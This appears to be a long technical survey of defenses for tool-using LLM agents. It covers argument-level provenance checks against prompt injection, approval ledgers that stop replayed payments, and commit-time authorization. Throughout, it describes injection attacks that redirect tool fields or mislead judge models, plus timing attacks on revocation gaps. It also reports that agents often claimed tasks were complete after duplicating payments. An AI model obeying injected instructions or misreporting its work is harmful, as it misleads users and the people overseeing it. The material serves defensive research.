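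A protected field, such as the tool, the recipient or the path, selects, authorizes or sets the details of an effect. Writable context can't fill a protected field directly, but the agent needs the log to learn which file failed. CXI therefore uses typed releases, which are small, validated values that trusted code passes from writable context, each to one named field. The model can suggest a path, but trusted code puts it in standard form, checks it against the repository and issues the release.

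Text can also pass through as opaque data, which the agent may copy but which carries no authority. The same log can then be used in different ways:

| Field in the proposed call | What the log contains | What CXI does |
|---|---|---|
| File path | `src/refunds/total.py` | Accepts the path once trusted code has validated it |
| Tool | The name of a database administration tool | Rejects it, because only trusted policy can select the tool |
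| Approval | The word "approved" | Rejects it unless trusted code finds a real approval |
| Comment | The line that failed | Copies it as opaque data |

The release for the file path works only in that field, so the same path can't select a command or a CI job. Opaque data also keeps its history, so if a bot later reads the comment and can act on it, CXI treats the comment as writable context again. A field counts as harmless only if the tool ignores its contents, so a comment box that runs commands doesn't qualify. CXI rejects any call with a field that the policy doesn't classify.

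### Tracing influence

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, had already argued for checking arguments separately. If a user asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to their boss, the page has to influence the email's body but should not influence the recipient. A rule for the whole call either blocks the task or lets the page redirect the email. Their system, PACT, sets a minimum trust level for each argument according to its role. When the agent combines two values, the result gets the lower of their trust levels:

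trust(v₁ and v₂ combined) = min(trust(v₁), trust(v₂)).

A summary of a trusted note and an untrusted page is therefore untrusted.

CXI also tracks influence that doesn't involve copied text. The tool name `repo.write_file` may come from a trusted list, but if the log caused the agent to choose it, CXI counts the choice as influenced by the log. Such influence is hard to trace because a language model mixes everything it reads. *PACE* (2026), which describes another provenance system, notes that the identifiers attached to values "do not survive the model", so that system's guarantee covers only a narrow set of cases.

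CXI avoids this problem by controlling what the model is given when it writes a protected field. If the operator runs the model on its own machines, the full design generates each protected field separately, from a prompt that contains only trusted state and the releases valid for that field. With a hosted model, one step extracts typed facts from the log, and a separate step that never receives the log fills the protected fields. The operator can show what it sent to the provider, but not what happened inside the provider's system.

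Both methods need correct labels. Fan and colleagues found that automatic labeling on 20 real MCP tools assigned 87.1% of roles and 77.4% of provenance labels correctly. CXI rejects a protected field whose provenance is unknown, but it can't detect a wrong label that was assigned confidently.

A trusted source can also supply the wrong value. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send a summary to their manager, and an agent that picks the legal team's address from the company directory. A check of provenance alone allowed all 50 unauthorized calls of this kind. The paper's system, IntentFlow, also compares each value with what the user asked for. It blocked all 50 and completed all 50 legitimate tasks, although the test gave it the correct intent and argument roles. When IntentFlow had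 to infer argument roles in other companies' tools, it missed 25.9% of the arguments that carried authority.

CXI similarly distinguishes between influencing a protected field and authorizing its value. Every source that influenced the field must be allowed to do so, and at least one must authorize the exact value. The legal team's address would pass only if the policy lets the directory authorize recipients, not just influence the choice.

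### Six steps from proposal to execution

CXI's name for the action record is the action manifest. Besides the call itself, it identifies the account the action runs under, the policy version and the state of the system at the time of the check. It also contains digests of the evidence for each authorization and a nonce. A gate in front of the tool takes each proposal through six steps:

1. It canonicalizes the call into a manifest.
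2. It checks that each protected field has authority for its value.
3. It checks that any payload, such as a patch, would have exactly the effect that a validator authorized.
4. It checks for permission to make the call at all, and that this permission names the same manifest.
5. It uses up that permission and receives an execution lease, which allows one run.
6. It executes the action through the protected tool, which requires the lease.

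For a manifest m, the condition is

Admit(m) ⇒ Fields(m) ∧ Effects(m) ∧ Invoke(m).

All three parts must refer to the same manifest. Otherwise, an agent could combine a path authorized for one action with a patch authorized for another.

The fourth step is separate because a call with correct arguments may still be one that shouldn't happen. Suppose the shop has refunded 12.00 to Customer A, and the customer adds to the ticket that the money never arrived. The agent proposes the same refund again. Both fields have proper authority, since the supervisor set the amount and the order identifies the account, but the decision to pay a second time came from the ticket. Writable context can also influence when calls run, in what order, and how many go into a batch.

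The permission to call therefore specifies the tool, the operation, a retry limit, the call's place in the sequence and an expiry time. An agent can use a log as evidence that a deployment failed, but it may try again only if the policy allows it.

Santos-Grueiro tested whether the design needs all these checks by running partial versions on 20 attack cases. A version with only provenance checks on the arguments rejected 12 of the attacks. A version with permissions for individual fields but no record of authorized calls rejected 10, and one with such a record but no field checks rejected 8. The full design, CXI, rejected all 20 and allowed all six legitimate actions. The partial versions are simplified approximations, so the results support combining the checks but don't show how CXI compares with PACT or other real systems.

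### Authorizing an exact effect

The rule for protected fields would block most useful patches. A fix has to respond to the failed test, so the log influences it. The same is true of SQL statements and shell commands. Another program interprets these payloads, and their text alone doesn't determine what they will do.

CXI lets writable context influence such a payload but requires separate authorization for the payload's effect. An adapter, code written for one kind of tool, determines what the tool would do with the payload. A validator checks whether that effect is acceptable, and the manifest includes a digest of the authorized effect.

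| Payload | What the authorization fixes |
|---|---|
| Repository patch | The starting version, the affected paths, the old and new contents, file types and permissions, renames and links |
| SQL statement | The parsed statement, its parameters, the database structure, the role it runs under and what it may write |
| Shell command | The final arguments, environment variables and working directory, plus limits on files, network access and other processes |

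Suppose the refund software converts dollars to cents twice, and the agent proposes a one-line fix. A patch is a list of edits, so its result depends on the file it edits. The adapter describes the result in a record like this one, which uses made-up, shortened digests:

```text
repository     shop/refunds
base commit    4e1a
path           src/refunds/total.py
file type      ordinary file
old contents   91c0
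new contents   7bd2
```

The patch starts from the base commit, and the last two values are hashes of the whole file before and after the edit. The validator confirms that the task may change this path. It also rejects changes that disable CI, write secrets or add install hooks (commands that run when someone installs the software). If the patch passes, the digest of this record goes into the manifest. CXI then installs exactly that patch, even if it contains another bug.

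Suppose a colleague edits `total.py` before the patch runs. The repository has a new base commit, and the file no longer hashes to 91c0. The patch might still apply without an error, but it would produce a file that nobody checked, so CXI rejects it. CXI also rejects the patch if the path now leads to a different file or if someone adds a second file to the patch. Because the base commit covers the whole repository, an unrelated edit should also make CXI reject the patch. In a busy repository, the agent might often have to prepare and validate the same fix again.

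The data a SQL statement affects depends on the database structure and the role running it. But the structure doesn't include the rows, so a statement that cancels all unpaid orders could match 10 orders when the validator checks it and cancel 50 when it runs. To prevent this, the authorization would have to list the orders or limit their number.

The shell authorization fixes how a command starts and what it can reach, but it doesn't fix the command's effect. It covers most of the fields missing from OpenClaw's approvals. It doesn't list the contents of a script the command runs, so CXI would have to include the script in the snapshot of the system's state. Santos-Grueiro's 28 separate tests of exact-effect authorization all passed, but they covered only repository changes.

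### Results and assumptions

Santos-Grueiro ran 720 episodes on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that hides attackers' instructions in the emails, web pages and other material an agent reads during ordinary tasks. The episodes involved 1,739 model calls and produced 199 safe task completions. Those completions come from six experimental conditions combined, so they don't give CXI's own success rate. Under the conditions that used exact-effect authorization, the gate admitted 204 actions. None was an escape, Santos-Grueiro's term for an action with an unauthorized field, effect or call.

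In another 400 episodes, coding agents worked on software repositories and completed 231 tasks (58%) safely. In 73 episodes, the software couldn't parse the model's output. In 61, the output parsed but the proposed effect had no authorization. In the remaining 35, the action was authorized and ran but didn't complete the task. There were no observed escapes here either.

The models did propose unauthorized actions in separate tests that offered them a choice. In one set of adversarial cases, they chose an unauthorized field 196 times out of 300. A prompt that explained the field policy reduced this to 67. The gate blocked all of these choices, so good model behavior alone doesn't explain the absence of escapes.

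Even if the 204 actions were a random sample of real use, finding no escapes among them would be compatible with an escape rate of up to about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. The definition of an escape is a bigger limitation. If a validator wrongly accepts a harmful patch, the patch is authorized, so running it doesn't count as an escape.

The guarantee assumes that the policy classifies every field correctly, the provenance records capture every influence, the validators are sound and every route to an effect passes through the gate. The experiments mostly tested whether the gate enforces its rules under those assumptions. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges this and reports task quality separately. In an audit of 40 tasks, all passed through the gate as intended, but 11 needed further review for problems such as missing tests.

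Writing a correct policy takes considerable work. Santos-Grueiro's policies cover 24 tool interfaces with 149 fields, and an audit initially found 18 problems. Some payloads that could change a system's behavior were not classified that way, and some approvals relied on natural language. Santos-Grueiro designed CXI, so a company writing its own policies for the first time would probably make more mistakes.

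### Rules or a model as the validator

CXI enforces a validator's decision but doesn't specify how the validator reaches it. A shop can write a rule that compares a refund with the order, but not one for every request a user might make. *ToolFence* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to handle requests that such rules don't cover.

Before the agent reads any outside material, the model turns the user's request into a list of permissions. In the paper's example, the user has authorized one payment of $100 to BillPay. Ordinary code then compares every proposed call with the list, so it rejects a payment to Mallory even if a document contains an instruction to make it. The permission is close to act-bound authority because it fixes the recipient and the amount and allows one use. If the user doesn't know a value in advance, the permission can require that it come from a particular tool's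 output.

When no permission covers a call, a second model acts as a judge and decides whether to add one. Li and colleagues compared this arrangement with asking a judge about every call. They used the model Llama 3.3 70B and a mixture of attacks through tool output and stored memories:

| | No defense | Judge on every call | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 45.4% | 7.0% | 5.1% |
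| User tasks completed under attack | 40.1% | 42.0% | 44.3% |
| Judge calls per task | 0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Running time | 1.0× | 3.6× | 1.8× |

Most of the protection came from checking the arguments. Without those checks, 24.0% of attacks succeeded. The judge mainly helped agents finish their work. When the researchers removed its ability to add permissions, agents completed only 35.8% of tasks under attack, fewer than they completed with no defense.

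On AgentDojo, with the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to 0%. It was less effective against long-horizon attacks, which spread misleading text across several records that the agent reads during a task. These attacks still succeeded 29.4% of the time, compared with 76.3% without a defense. Li and colleagues explain that such text can make a harmful step look like a necessary part of the task, and the judge may then grant too broad a permission. This mistake can affect more than one call because, under the judge's instructions, each grant covers a class of future calls.

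*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) describes SARA, which relies more heavily on a model's judgment. Once any outside text has suggested an action, SARA reviews every later call that could have an outside effect, checking whether the call serves the user's goal, whether earlier authorized steps lead to it, and whether each argument has support. An address that first appeared in an outside instruction doesn't gain authority by reappearing in a later search result.

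In the main tests, at most 0.63% of attacks succeeded against SARA. SARA processed 1.9 to 2.2 times as much input text as an unprotected agent. According to the paper, SARA's judgments can be wrong in either direction, so an attack that misleads the reviewer can still succeed.

In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), rules make the final decision, and a model only supplies some of the facts they use. For a payment, the model might classify an argument as a payee and choose its origin from six options, such as "explicit user target" or "untrusted injected content", but it can't approve the payment. Ordinary code supplies other facts, including whether the task permits the tool, and applies the rules.

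A model also drafts the rules, but before the system goes into use. Z3, a program that solves logical conditions, then searches for a combination of facts r and a decision v such that

Domain(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v).

Here, Domain(r) means that the combination is possible, P describes what the rules decide, and A is a safety requirement. A solution is a case in which the rules break the requirement, so the rules need to change. If Z3 proves that no solution exists, the rules meet that requirement for every combination of facts in the system. The proof doesn't check whether the facts are true, so if the model labels an attacker's account as one that the user named, correct rules can still allow the payment.

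No attacks succeeded against ActGov on AgentDojo, and at most 0.7% succeeded on AgentDyn, a benchmark with less predictable tasks. But these attacks succeeded against unprotected models in only 3.1% to 6.9% of AgentDojo cases and 3.6% to 11.1% of AgentDyn cases. The results therefore don't show how ActGov would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

The rules also blocked some legitimate work. With DeepSeek-v4-pro, when there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 87.8% to 75.5% on AgentDojo and from 76.7% to 60.0% on AgentDyn. When Zhang and colleagues used the AgentDojo rules on AgentDyn, the agent completed only 10.0% of its tasks. Some rules are specific to workflows such as reading a bank balance after a payment, which helps explain why they don't transfer well.

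Rules like these suit a shop whose agent issues the same kinds of refund every day, since the shop can test them on past tickets and correct the ones that block valid payments. A general assistant that often gets new kinds of request would probably need something closer to ToolFence, where a model adds missing permissions and ordinary code checks the recipient and the amount.

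## Keeping one approval from running an action twice

Software can make the same payment twice under one approval, even when the recipient and amount are correct. Each permission in Das's drafts works only once, but an agent that proposes the same refund again can receive a second permission. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) propose CapLease, a system that counts uses of the person's decision rather than uses of a token.

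Suppose a user approves one payment of 40 to a supplier. The issuer creates a single-use token and the payment service pays, but its reply never reaches the agent, so the agent asks to make the payment again. An issuer that only keeps a list of used tokens can reject the old token, but the list gives it no basis for refusing a new one for the same payment.

One approval can also run an action twice if the network delivers the agent's request twice, if the agent hands the task to another agent that makes its own request, or if two workers present the same token at the same moment.

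### What counts as one approval

CapLease gives each action an identity that doesn't depend on any token:

σ = (P, h_c, h_a, R).

P is the user, h_c and h_a are hashes of the operation and its complete arguments, and R is the target resource. A confirmation event, e, is one recorded decision by the user about the action on the screen. It includes a budget b, which is the number of times the action may run, not an amount of money as in AP2. Together they make one authorization:

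α = (σ, e, b).

Xu and colleagues define semantic replay as exceeding this budget, b, even if each token works only once. Software can exceed the budget by making too many permissions available, letting too many calls start, or causing too many effects. CapLease aims to keep all three counts at or below b.

The record also lists the agent that may act, the session, the task and the policy version. These details limit where the approval is valid, but changing them doesn't create another approval. If a second agent takes over the task, it gets the remaining budget rather than a new one.

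### Issue, prepare, commit

CapLease stores each authorization in a ledger, a database that survives crashes. A budget of b gives the record b slots, and each slot goes through three stages:

| Stage | What the software does | What the ledger then contains |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | Confirms that the user's decision covers this action, then creates a record or returns the existing one | The action identity, confirmation, budget, context, validity period and record number, with the slot marked "issued" |
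| Prepare | Checks the permission just before the call and claims the slot in one step | The slot marked "prepared", with an idempotency key |
| Commit | Compares the key in the service's receipt with the stored key | The slot marked "committed" |

The ledger accepts only one record for each pair of action identity and confirmation, so a repeated request returns the existing record. If eight workers try to claim the same slot, only one can succeed. An operator can revoke a slot until a worker claims it. An agent that delegates the task must give up part of its budget.

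An idempotency key is a label that lets a service recognize a repeated request. CapLease computes it from the record number ν, the slot number j and the tool's name:

k = H(ν ‖ j ‖ tool),

where ‖ joins the values. Every retry for that slot therefore has the same key, even after a restart.

Xu and colleagues also built Server Ledger, a version that sends the agent's side only a reference to the record instead of the authenticated copy that CapLease sends. Both gave the same protection against replay, so a developer can choose either format as long as the ledger behind it is durable.

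### The experiments

Xu and colleagues tested how often agents propose an action again when its outcome is uncertain. They gave three families of models 282 high-risk actions, simulated four kinds of uncertain outcome, and ran each combination three times, for 10,152 runs. The agents proposed an equivalent call in 39.8% of runs. The rate was 58% after a lost reply, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result, and 24% after a delegation or restart. Every run included an uncertain outcome, so agents would repeat calls much less often in ordinary use.

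The researchers then compared controls on 282 workflows. Besides PACT, they tested Progent, which applies privilege rules, AIRGuard, which checks authority when an action runs, and SUDP, which grants one use of an exact operation. The table gives the share of each kind of failure that got through:

| Control | Unauthorized first action | Changed arguments | New permission for a used approval | Same permission used twice |
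|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority check alone | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ledger alone | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 11.0% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Authority check with CapLease | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server Ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 100% results follow almost directly from the designs, since a system with no record of past approvals can't detect when an agent reuses one. They show a gap in these systems but not how often it would matter. The token-based comparison also assumes that the issuer creates a new token without prompting the user again. A runtime that requires approval for every call would prompt the user a second time instead of silently paying.

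CapLease and Server Ledger had no failures in tests of simultaneous requests, stolen permissions, replayed confirmations, delegation and revocation. In 7,896 tests with budgets of 1, 2, 5 or 10, CapLease never exceeded the budget. The researchers also killed and restarted the software 12,000 times, at twelve different points. These crashes led to duplicate effects only when the receiving service ignored the idempotency key.

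The paper doesn't separately count the harmless retries that the ledger refused, but the closest results are favorable. The full budget was usable in all 1,128 legitimate budget configurations, every prepared or committed operation was recoverable after a crash, and all 97 harmless actions in a smaller test succeeded. Explaining a refusal also helped agents recover from it. On 100 tasks under attack, agents safely completed 9 without structured feedback, 37 with it, and 55 when they used the reason for the refusal to plan again.

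The ledger adds little delay. Issuing, preparing and committing took 0.92 milliseconds on average, and 95% of runs took no more than 1.41 milliseconds. With eight workers, the system handled 4,650 operations a second.

Preventing a repeated action depends on recognizing equivalent calls. Xu and colleagues tested 324 pairs of equivalent calls and 324 pairs of calls with different effects. Rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent pairs that got different identities from 13.9% to 0.9%, and no pair with different effects got the same identity. The issuer should refuse to apply an old confirmation to a call with a new identity, so the remaining mismatches would probably mean asking the user again.

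The inputs that CapLease trusts are a bigger weakness. When the researchers wrongly labeled tools with side effects as read-only, 97.1% of 9,584 security cases ended in an unsafe action. When they labeled outside text as the user's own, the rate was 94.1%. The guarantee also requires that nobody restores the ledger from an older copy. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) shows in LangGraph that such a rollback can let one approval authorize a second payment.

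### A payment of 40 and a crash

Suppose the user approves the payment of 40 with a budget of 1. The payment service sends the money, but the agent's host crashes before recording the payment. After the restart, the agent finds an open invoice and no receipt, so it proposes the payment again.

With a single-use token, the issuer rejects the old token and creates a new one. The service accepts it, and the supplier receives 80.

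With the ledger, the issuer finds the existing record and doesn't create another. The slot is marked "prepared", which means the host was allowed to pay. The host could have crashed just before sending the request or just after the service paid, and the ledger would look the same in both cases. If the service ignores idempotency keys, retrying may pay the supplier twice, and not retrying may leave the supplier unpaid.

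If the service honors the key, the host resends the request with the same key. The service finds that it has already paid under that key and returns the original receipt. The ledger marks the slot "committed", and the total stays at 40.

| Design | Total if the crash came after the payment | Total if the crash came before it |
|---|---|---|
| Single-use token, then a new one | 80 | 40 |
| Ledger and a retry, but the service ignores the key | 80 | 40 |
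| Ledger and no retry | 40 | 0 |
| Ledger and a retry, and the service honors the key | 40 | 40 |

Some designs never retry. In *Agenra* (2026), each permit allows one dispatch, even if the tool fails. In *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), an approval also stays used after a crash. Never retrying is a sensible default for a payment service without keys, because the shop can pay a late invoice but may struggle to recover a duplicate payment. Someone still has to check whether the payment went through.

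### Why checking first is not enough

The host could instead look up the payment before trying again. Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that this can't always work if the service doesn't accept keys. Suppose a payment request times out. It may never run, or it may be delayed and run later. Until a delayed payment appears, every lookup finds no payment in either case, so the host can't tell which happened.

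If the request never runs, the only way to complete the task is to send it again. Suppose a recovery rule always does so within a time T, and lookups lag behind reality by λ. Whenever

δ > T + λ,

the rule sends the second request before the first one becomes visible, and both go through. If the service guarantees a maximum delay, the host can wait that long, plus the lag, before looking. Few services publish such a limit.

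Li tested nine recent models on six simulated services in 25,930 runs. Frontier models that had been told to act exactly once usually checked before retrying, and duplicated 0.5% of actions after a lost reply. The rate was 56% when the original request was still on its way and 74% when the network delivered a request twice. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

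Adding keys to every operation that needed them reduced the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The 432 retries of delayed requests that reused the original key produced no duplicates. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent left the key off its first attempt or changed it for the retry.

Waiting was slower and less reliable than using keys. When delays varied widely, a rule that waited up to an hour before checking produced exactly one effect in 84% of runs and took an average of 49.9 simulated minutes per run. Keys that software attached automatically produced exactly one effect in 94% of runs and took 1.5 minutes.

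Software, rather than the model, should also choose the key. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a timed-out request with its valid key and mentioned a second, invalid key. Luna retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt called the invalid key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models made no mistakes. CapLease avoids this problem by taking its key from the ledger.

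### What the payment service must supply

Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, describe the service's side in an IETF working-group draft. A service should:

- answer a repeated request consistently with the completed original
- reject a key that arrives with different contents, such as a new amount
- report a conflict if the original request is still running
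- publish how long its keys remain valid

According to the draft, a client can't assume that a service supports idempotency keys unless it has that information in advance. The service also has to record the key and make the payment in one atomic step. Otherwise, if it crashes between the two, its records won't show whether it made the payment.

Keys also expire. According to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, the company's older API keeps them for at least 24 hours, after which reusing one can start a new payment. Stripe's newer API has a 30-day window. With the older API, an agent whose host has been down for two days should look up the payment instead of retrying it, so the ledger needs to record the time of the first attempt.

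Even with a valid key, a retry may not show whether the action ran. If Stripe's older API returned a server error for the first request, a retry with the same key returns the same error, although the payment may have gone through. Stripe tells developers to check the payment itself before starting another.

*From Evidence to Effect* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes WTB, a system with a similar lookup. If the receiving service finds the key, WTB uses the original receipt. If the service confirms that nothing happened, WTB rechecks the authority and retries. Otherwise, the action stays pending. Without this recovery step, WTB caused no unsafe effects in 120 test cases but failed to finish six legitimate actions. Without the step that uses up an approval, it caused 12 unsafe effects.

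### When the user wants to pay twice

A user may want to pay the same supplier 40 twice, perhaps for two identical deliveries. Both payments have the same action identity, so a system that blocked every repeat would refuse the second. CapLease allows it if the user confirms again, because a new confirmation creates a new record and a new key. The user can also approve both payments at once with a budget of 2, which has two slots with different numbers and therefore different keys.

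Keys made only from a payment's details would merge two identical payments. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* recommends hashing the workflow's identifier, the type of task and the request. This separates identical payments in different workflows, but not in the same one. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, hash the agent, action, contents and a time period. Two identical payments intended in the same period would still share a key, and a retry after a crash could get a new key if the software recomputed it in the next period.

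CapLease instead relies on correctly distinguishing a repeated confirmation from a new one. A double click or a resent approval message must count as a repeat, and a later decision to pay again as new. This can go wrong after a crash if the agent asks, "Pay 40 to this supplier?" and the user agrees because the first payment seems to have failed. The ledger would accept the answer as a new approval, and the supplier would receive 80. To prevent this, the approval screen could show that an identical payment is already complete or still unresolved.

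## Commit-time authorization: approvals that lapse before the action runs

A ledger can show that an approval is unused, but not that it is still valid. Suppose a supervisor approves a refund of 12.00 for a damaged item at ten o'clock, and at eleven a colleague sends the customer a replacement instead. If the agent issues the refund at noon, the amount and payee are unchanged, the digests match, and the approval is unused, but the shop no longer owes the money. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin course slides, lists "An approval, once given, stays valid until it is used" as a common misunderstanding.

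### Acting on old information

Earlier research studied a broader problem, in which an agent checks something and then acts after it has changed. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a benchmark called TOCTOU-Bench, named after the time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw. They manually reviewed 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls and judged that in 56 of them, a later call could rely on something an earlier call had read. For example, an agent might read a calendar and then book a meeting, assuming the time is still free.

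They tested three defenses, using GPT-4o as the main model. Rewriting the user's prompt reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53, and an automatic monitor detected at most 25% of the vulnerable sequences. Merging two tool calls into one shortened the gap between them, because the model no longer had to interpret the first result before making the second call. With all three defenses, the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the average gap fell by 95%, from 1.77 seconds to 0.08.

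Web pages can also change while an agent is deciding what to click. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they built and five real websites. In one case, the agent was allowed to spend up to $600 on a ticket, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while it was planning. All ten agents failed whenever a value changed or a time limit ran out. Seven also clicked the wrong thing when the page layout changed. The other three avoided this by clicking named page elements instead of screen coordinates.

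The researchers then added a check to one agent. It records page changes while the model plans, and cancels the action if it finds any. With the check, the flaw appeared in 0% of cases, down from 100%, whereas a warning in the prompt had no measurable effect. The check takes less than 0.05 seconds per step, but it leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the click, because browsers cannot check and click in one step. When the researchers timed page changes to hit this gap, they succeeded in two or three of every 1,000 attempts. A harmless change, such as a new advertisement, can also cancel the action.

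In these studies, the agent could in principle have noticed the change by rechecking the page or file. But an approval can also lapse because the supervisor has withdrawn it, even if the ticket, amount and page stay the same.

### What a complete justification contains

Santos-Grueiro addresses this case in the paper that also collected the seventeen advisories. The proposed rule, commit-time authorization, requires one complete and current justification for the exact effect at the moment it happens. A justification can have five parts:

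| Part | What must be true when the action runs | For the shop's refund |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Someone with authority has approved the action and hasn't withdrawn the approval | The supervisor still approves |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval haven't changed | The ticket is at the version the supervisor read |
| Dependencies | Any steps the action relies on are complete | Staff have finished inspecting the item |
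| Binding | The approval covers this exact effect | It names 12.00 and Customer A's account |
| Eligibility | The run or route behind the action may still act | Nobody has canceled the agent's run |

Each policy specifies which parts an action needs. The grant and the binding are always required, but a simple action may have no dependencies.

Let *a* be the action, σ the state of the system when the action runs, and K the set of justifications available for it. The rule is

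Authorized(σ, a, K) ⇔ ∃J ∈ K : Valid(σ, a, J),

where Valid(σ, a, J) means that every part the policy requires is present in J and holds for this action in this state. In words, at least one justification has to pass the whole test by itself. If two supervisors have each approved the refund and one withdraws, the refund can still go out on the other's approval, provided that approval is complete and current.

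### Two approvals that don't add up to one

The rule also prevents software from combining parts of different approvals to justify an action. In Santos-Grueiro's example, someone gives approval 3 for a change to a ticket when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8. Someone gives approval 4 for the same change and later withdraws that approval.

| | Still in force? | Given at the ticket's current version? |
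|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, at version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes, at version 8 |

Neither approval is enough to allow the change. But a program that checks the grant and the premise separately can still allow it, by combining the grant from approval 3, which nobody has withdrawn, with the premise from approval 4, which correctly gives the ticket's version as 8. Both parts are current, but nobody who still approves the change has approved it for version 8. In the shop example, version 8 might be the edit that records the replacement.

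To prevent this, each part carries the identifier of the justification it belongs to, and CommitGate, the software that applies the rule, requires all the identifiers to match. If approval 4 were still in force, the mixed justification would fail but approval 4's own justification would pass, so the ban on mixing would not block the action as long as the agent presented that complete justification.

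This protection depends on the services that issue the parts. If a service reused an identifier, or attached a premise naming version 8 to approval 3, the bad justification would look complete. This kind of pooling appears only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed, so there is no evidence yet that it happens in released products. In those cases, the change went through when the identifier check was missing.

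### Checking and writing in one step

When an agent proposes an action, CommitGate authenticates the parts of each justification, looks up the current state, and tests whether the justification covers the action. CommitGate also reports when a required part is missing, which helps a developer tell incomplete evidence from a lapsed approval.

The supervisor could withdraw an approval just after a check finds it valid, so the enforcement point has to check again in the same indivisible step as the write. A database can hold a lock while it checks the approval and makes the change, so a withdrawal has to happen before both or after both. Git can make a branch update conditional on the approval record and the branch both still having their expected values.

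Santos-Grueiro compared several checks in 300 runs with separate services for approvals and tickets. The ticket stayed at version 7 while the approval changed:

| What the software checks | If a newer approval has already replaced the old one | If someone withdraws the approval after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The write goes through | The write goes through |
| The ticket's version, in the same step as the write | The write goes through | The write goes through |
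| Both services, before a separate write | Refused | The write goes through |
| CommitGate with a reservation | Refused | Refused |

Checking the ticket's version doesn't help here because the version hasn't changed. Checking both services helps only if the approval changes early enough for the check to catch it. All the designs allowed the write when the original approval was current or a fresh approval covered the same effect. The reservation in the last row is a short-lived permission that carries the approval service's decision to the ticket service.

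Independent tests also found a gap between a separate approval check and the write. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, ran sixteen kinds of infrastructure operation on a PostgreSQL database. When they placed revocations in this gap, unsafe writes made up 9.1% of all trials, a total that includes many trials without a revocation. When changes arrived at random times, the figure was at most 0.5%. The gap therefore causes few unsafe writes in ordinary use, but someone who can time a change could exploit it.

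Even a check inside the write may not be enough if the relevant fact is stored elsewhere. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, a database command was written to delete a file record only if no other record referred to it. When another program was adding a reference at the same time, the command checked an older view of the database and made the unsafe deletion in all 100 trials. Requiring both programs to take the same lock first prevented this and raised the median deletion time from 2.11 to 2.31 milliseconds.

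### Which changes should matter

Adding a harmless note to a support ticket may change the ticket's version number. A rule that ties approval to the version would then block an approved refund, while a rule that checks only the relevant facts would allow it. In 1,600 of Zheng and colleagues' trials with harmless changes, a version check blocked 80% of the actions, and a check of the relevant facts blocked none. Both checks prevented every unsafe write that the declared conditions covered.

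The facts check works only if someone has listed all the relevant facts. The researchers also tried five hazards that the listed conditions didn't cover, such as an approval that had expired. The facts check missed all five. The version check stopped the three that changed the main record but missed the two that changed other tables. A developer who can't list the relevant facts with confidence may prefer the version check and accept some needless refusals.

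The expected version should come from the software's record of what the agent read. When Zheng and colleagues used the version number the model wrote in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because the model sometimes wrote a number that matched the changed record. No decisions led to unsafe writes when they used the number the software had recorded.

Many actions can depend on the same fact, such as how much of a budget remains. As with AP2's budgets, if the software checks two requests at the same moment, both can spend the same remaining money. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives an example in which a team has spent 9 of its 10 budget credits, and two simultaneous transfers of 1 credit from different accounts bring the total spent to 11. Refund limits can fail in the same way, even when the two refunds are for different customers.

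Waiting for a person makes this more likely. Peng and Wu simulated transfers that waited for approval while other transfers competed for the same budget. Rechecking the budget after approval prevented overspending, but every pending approval became useless because a competing transfer had already taken the money. Reserving the money when the review began preserved every approval and let the software reject competing transfers immediately. A shop that does this avoids asking a supervisor to approve a refund that the budget can no longer cover, but it ties up money during the review even for refunds that the supervisor then rejects.

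A larger simulation used scripted purchases without a language model. With the policy engine and cost limits from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, on average 12.6 of 71.6 completed purchases had lost their authorization before they took effect. Purchases stayed within the toolkit's own cost limit, but team budgets and stock levels changed between the decision and the purchase. Peng and Wu's system, MasuGate, coordinated the policy check with the database changes, so no purchase took effect after losing its authorization.

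### When the approval and the money have different owners

A shop may keep approvals in one system and make payments through another. Neither system can lock the other's records, so the approval could change while the payment is in progress. Santos-Grueiro handles this with the reservation. The approval service checks the justification and issues a single-use permission that names the approval, the exact effect, the policy and resource versions, an expiry time and a nonce. The resource's owner checks this permission and uses it up in the same step as the write.

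The cost is that withdrawing the approval doesn't cancel a reservation that already exists. If the reservation lasts for a time τ and each service's clock is within ε of a common time, then

time of use − time of issue ≤ τ + 2ε.

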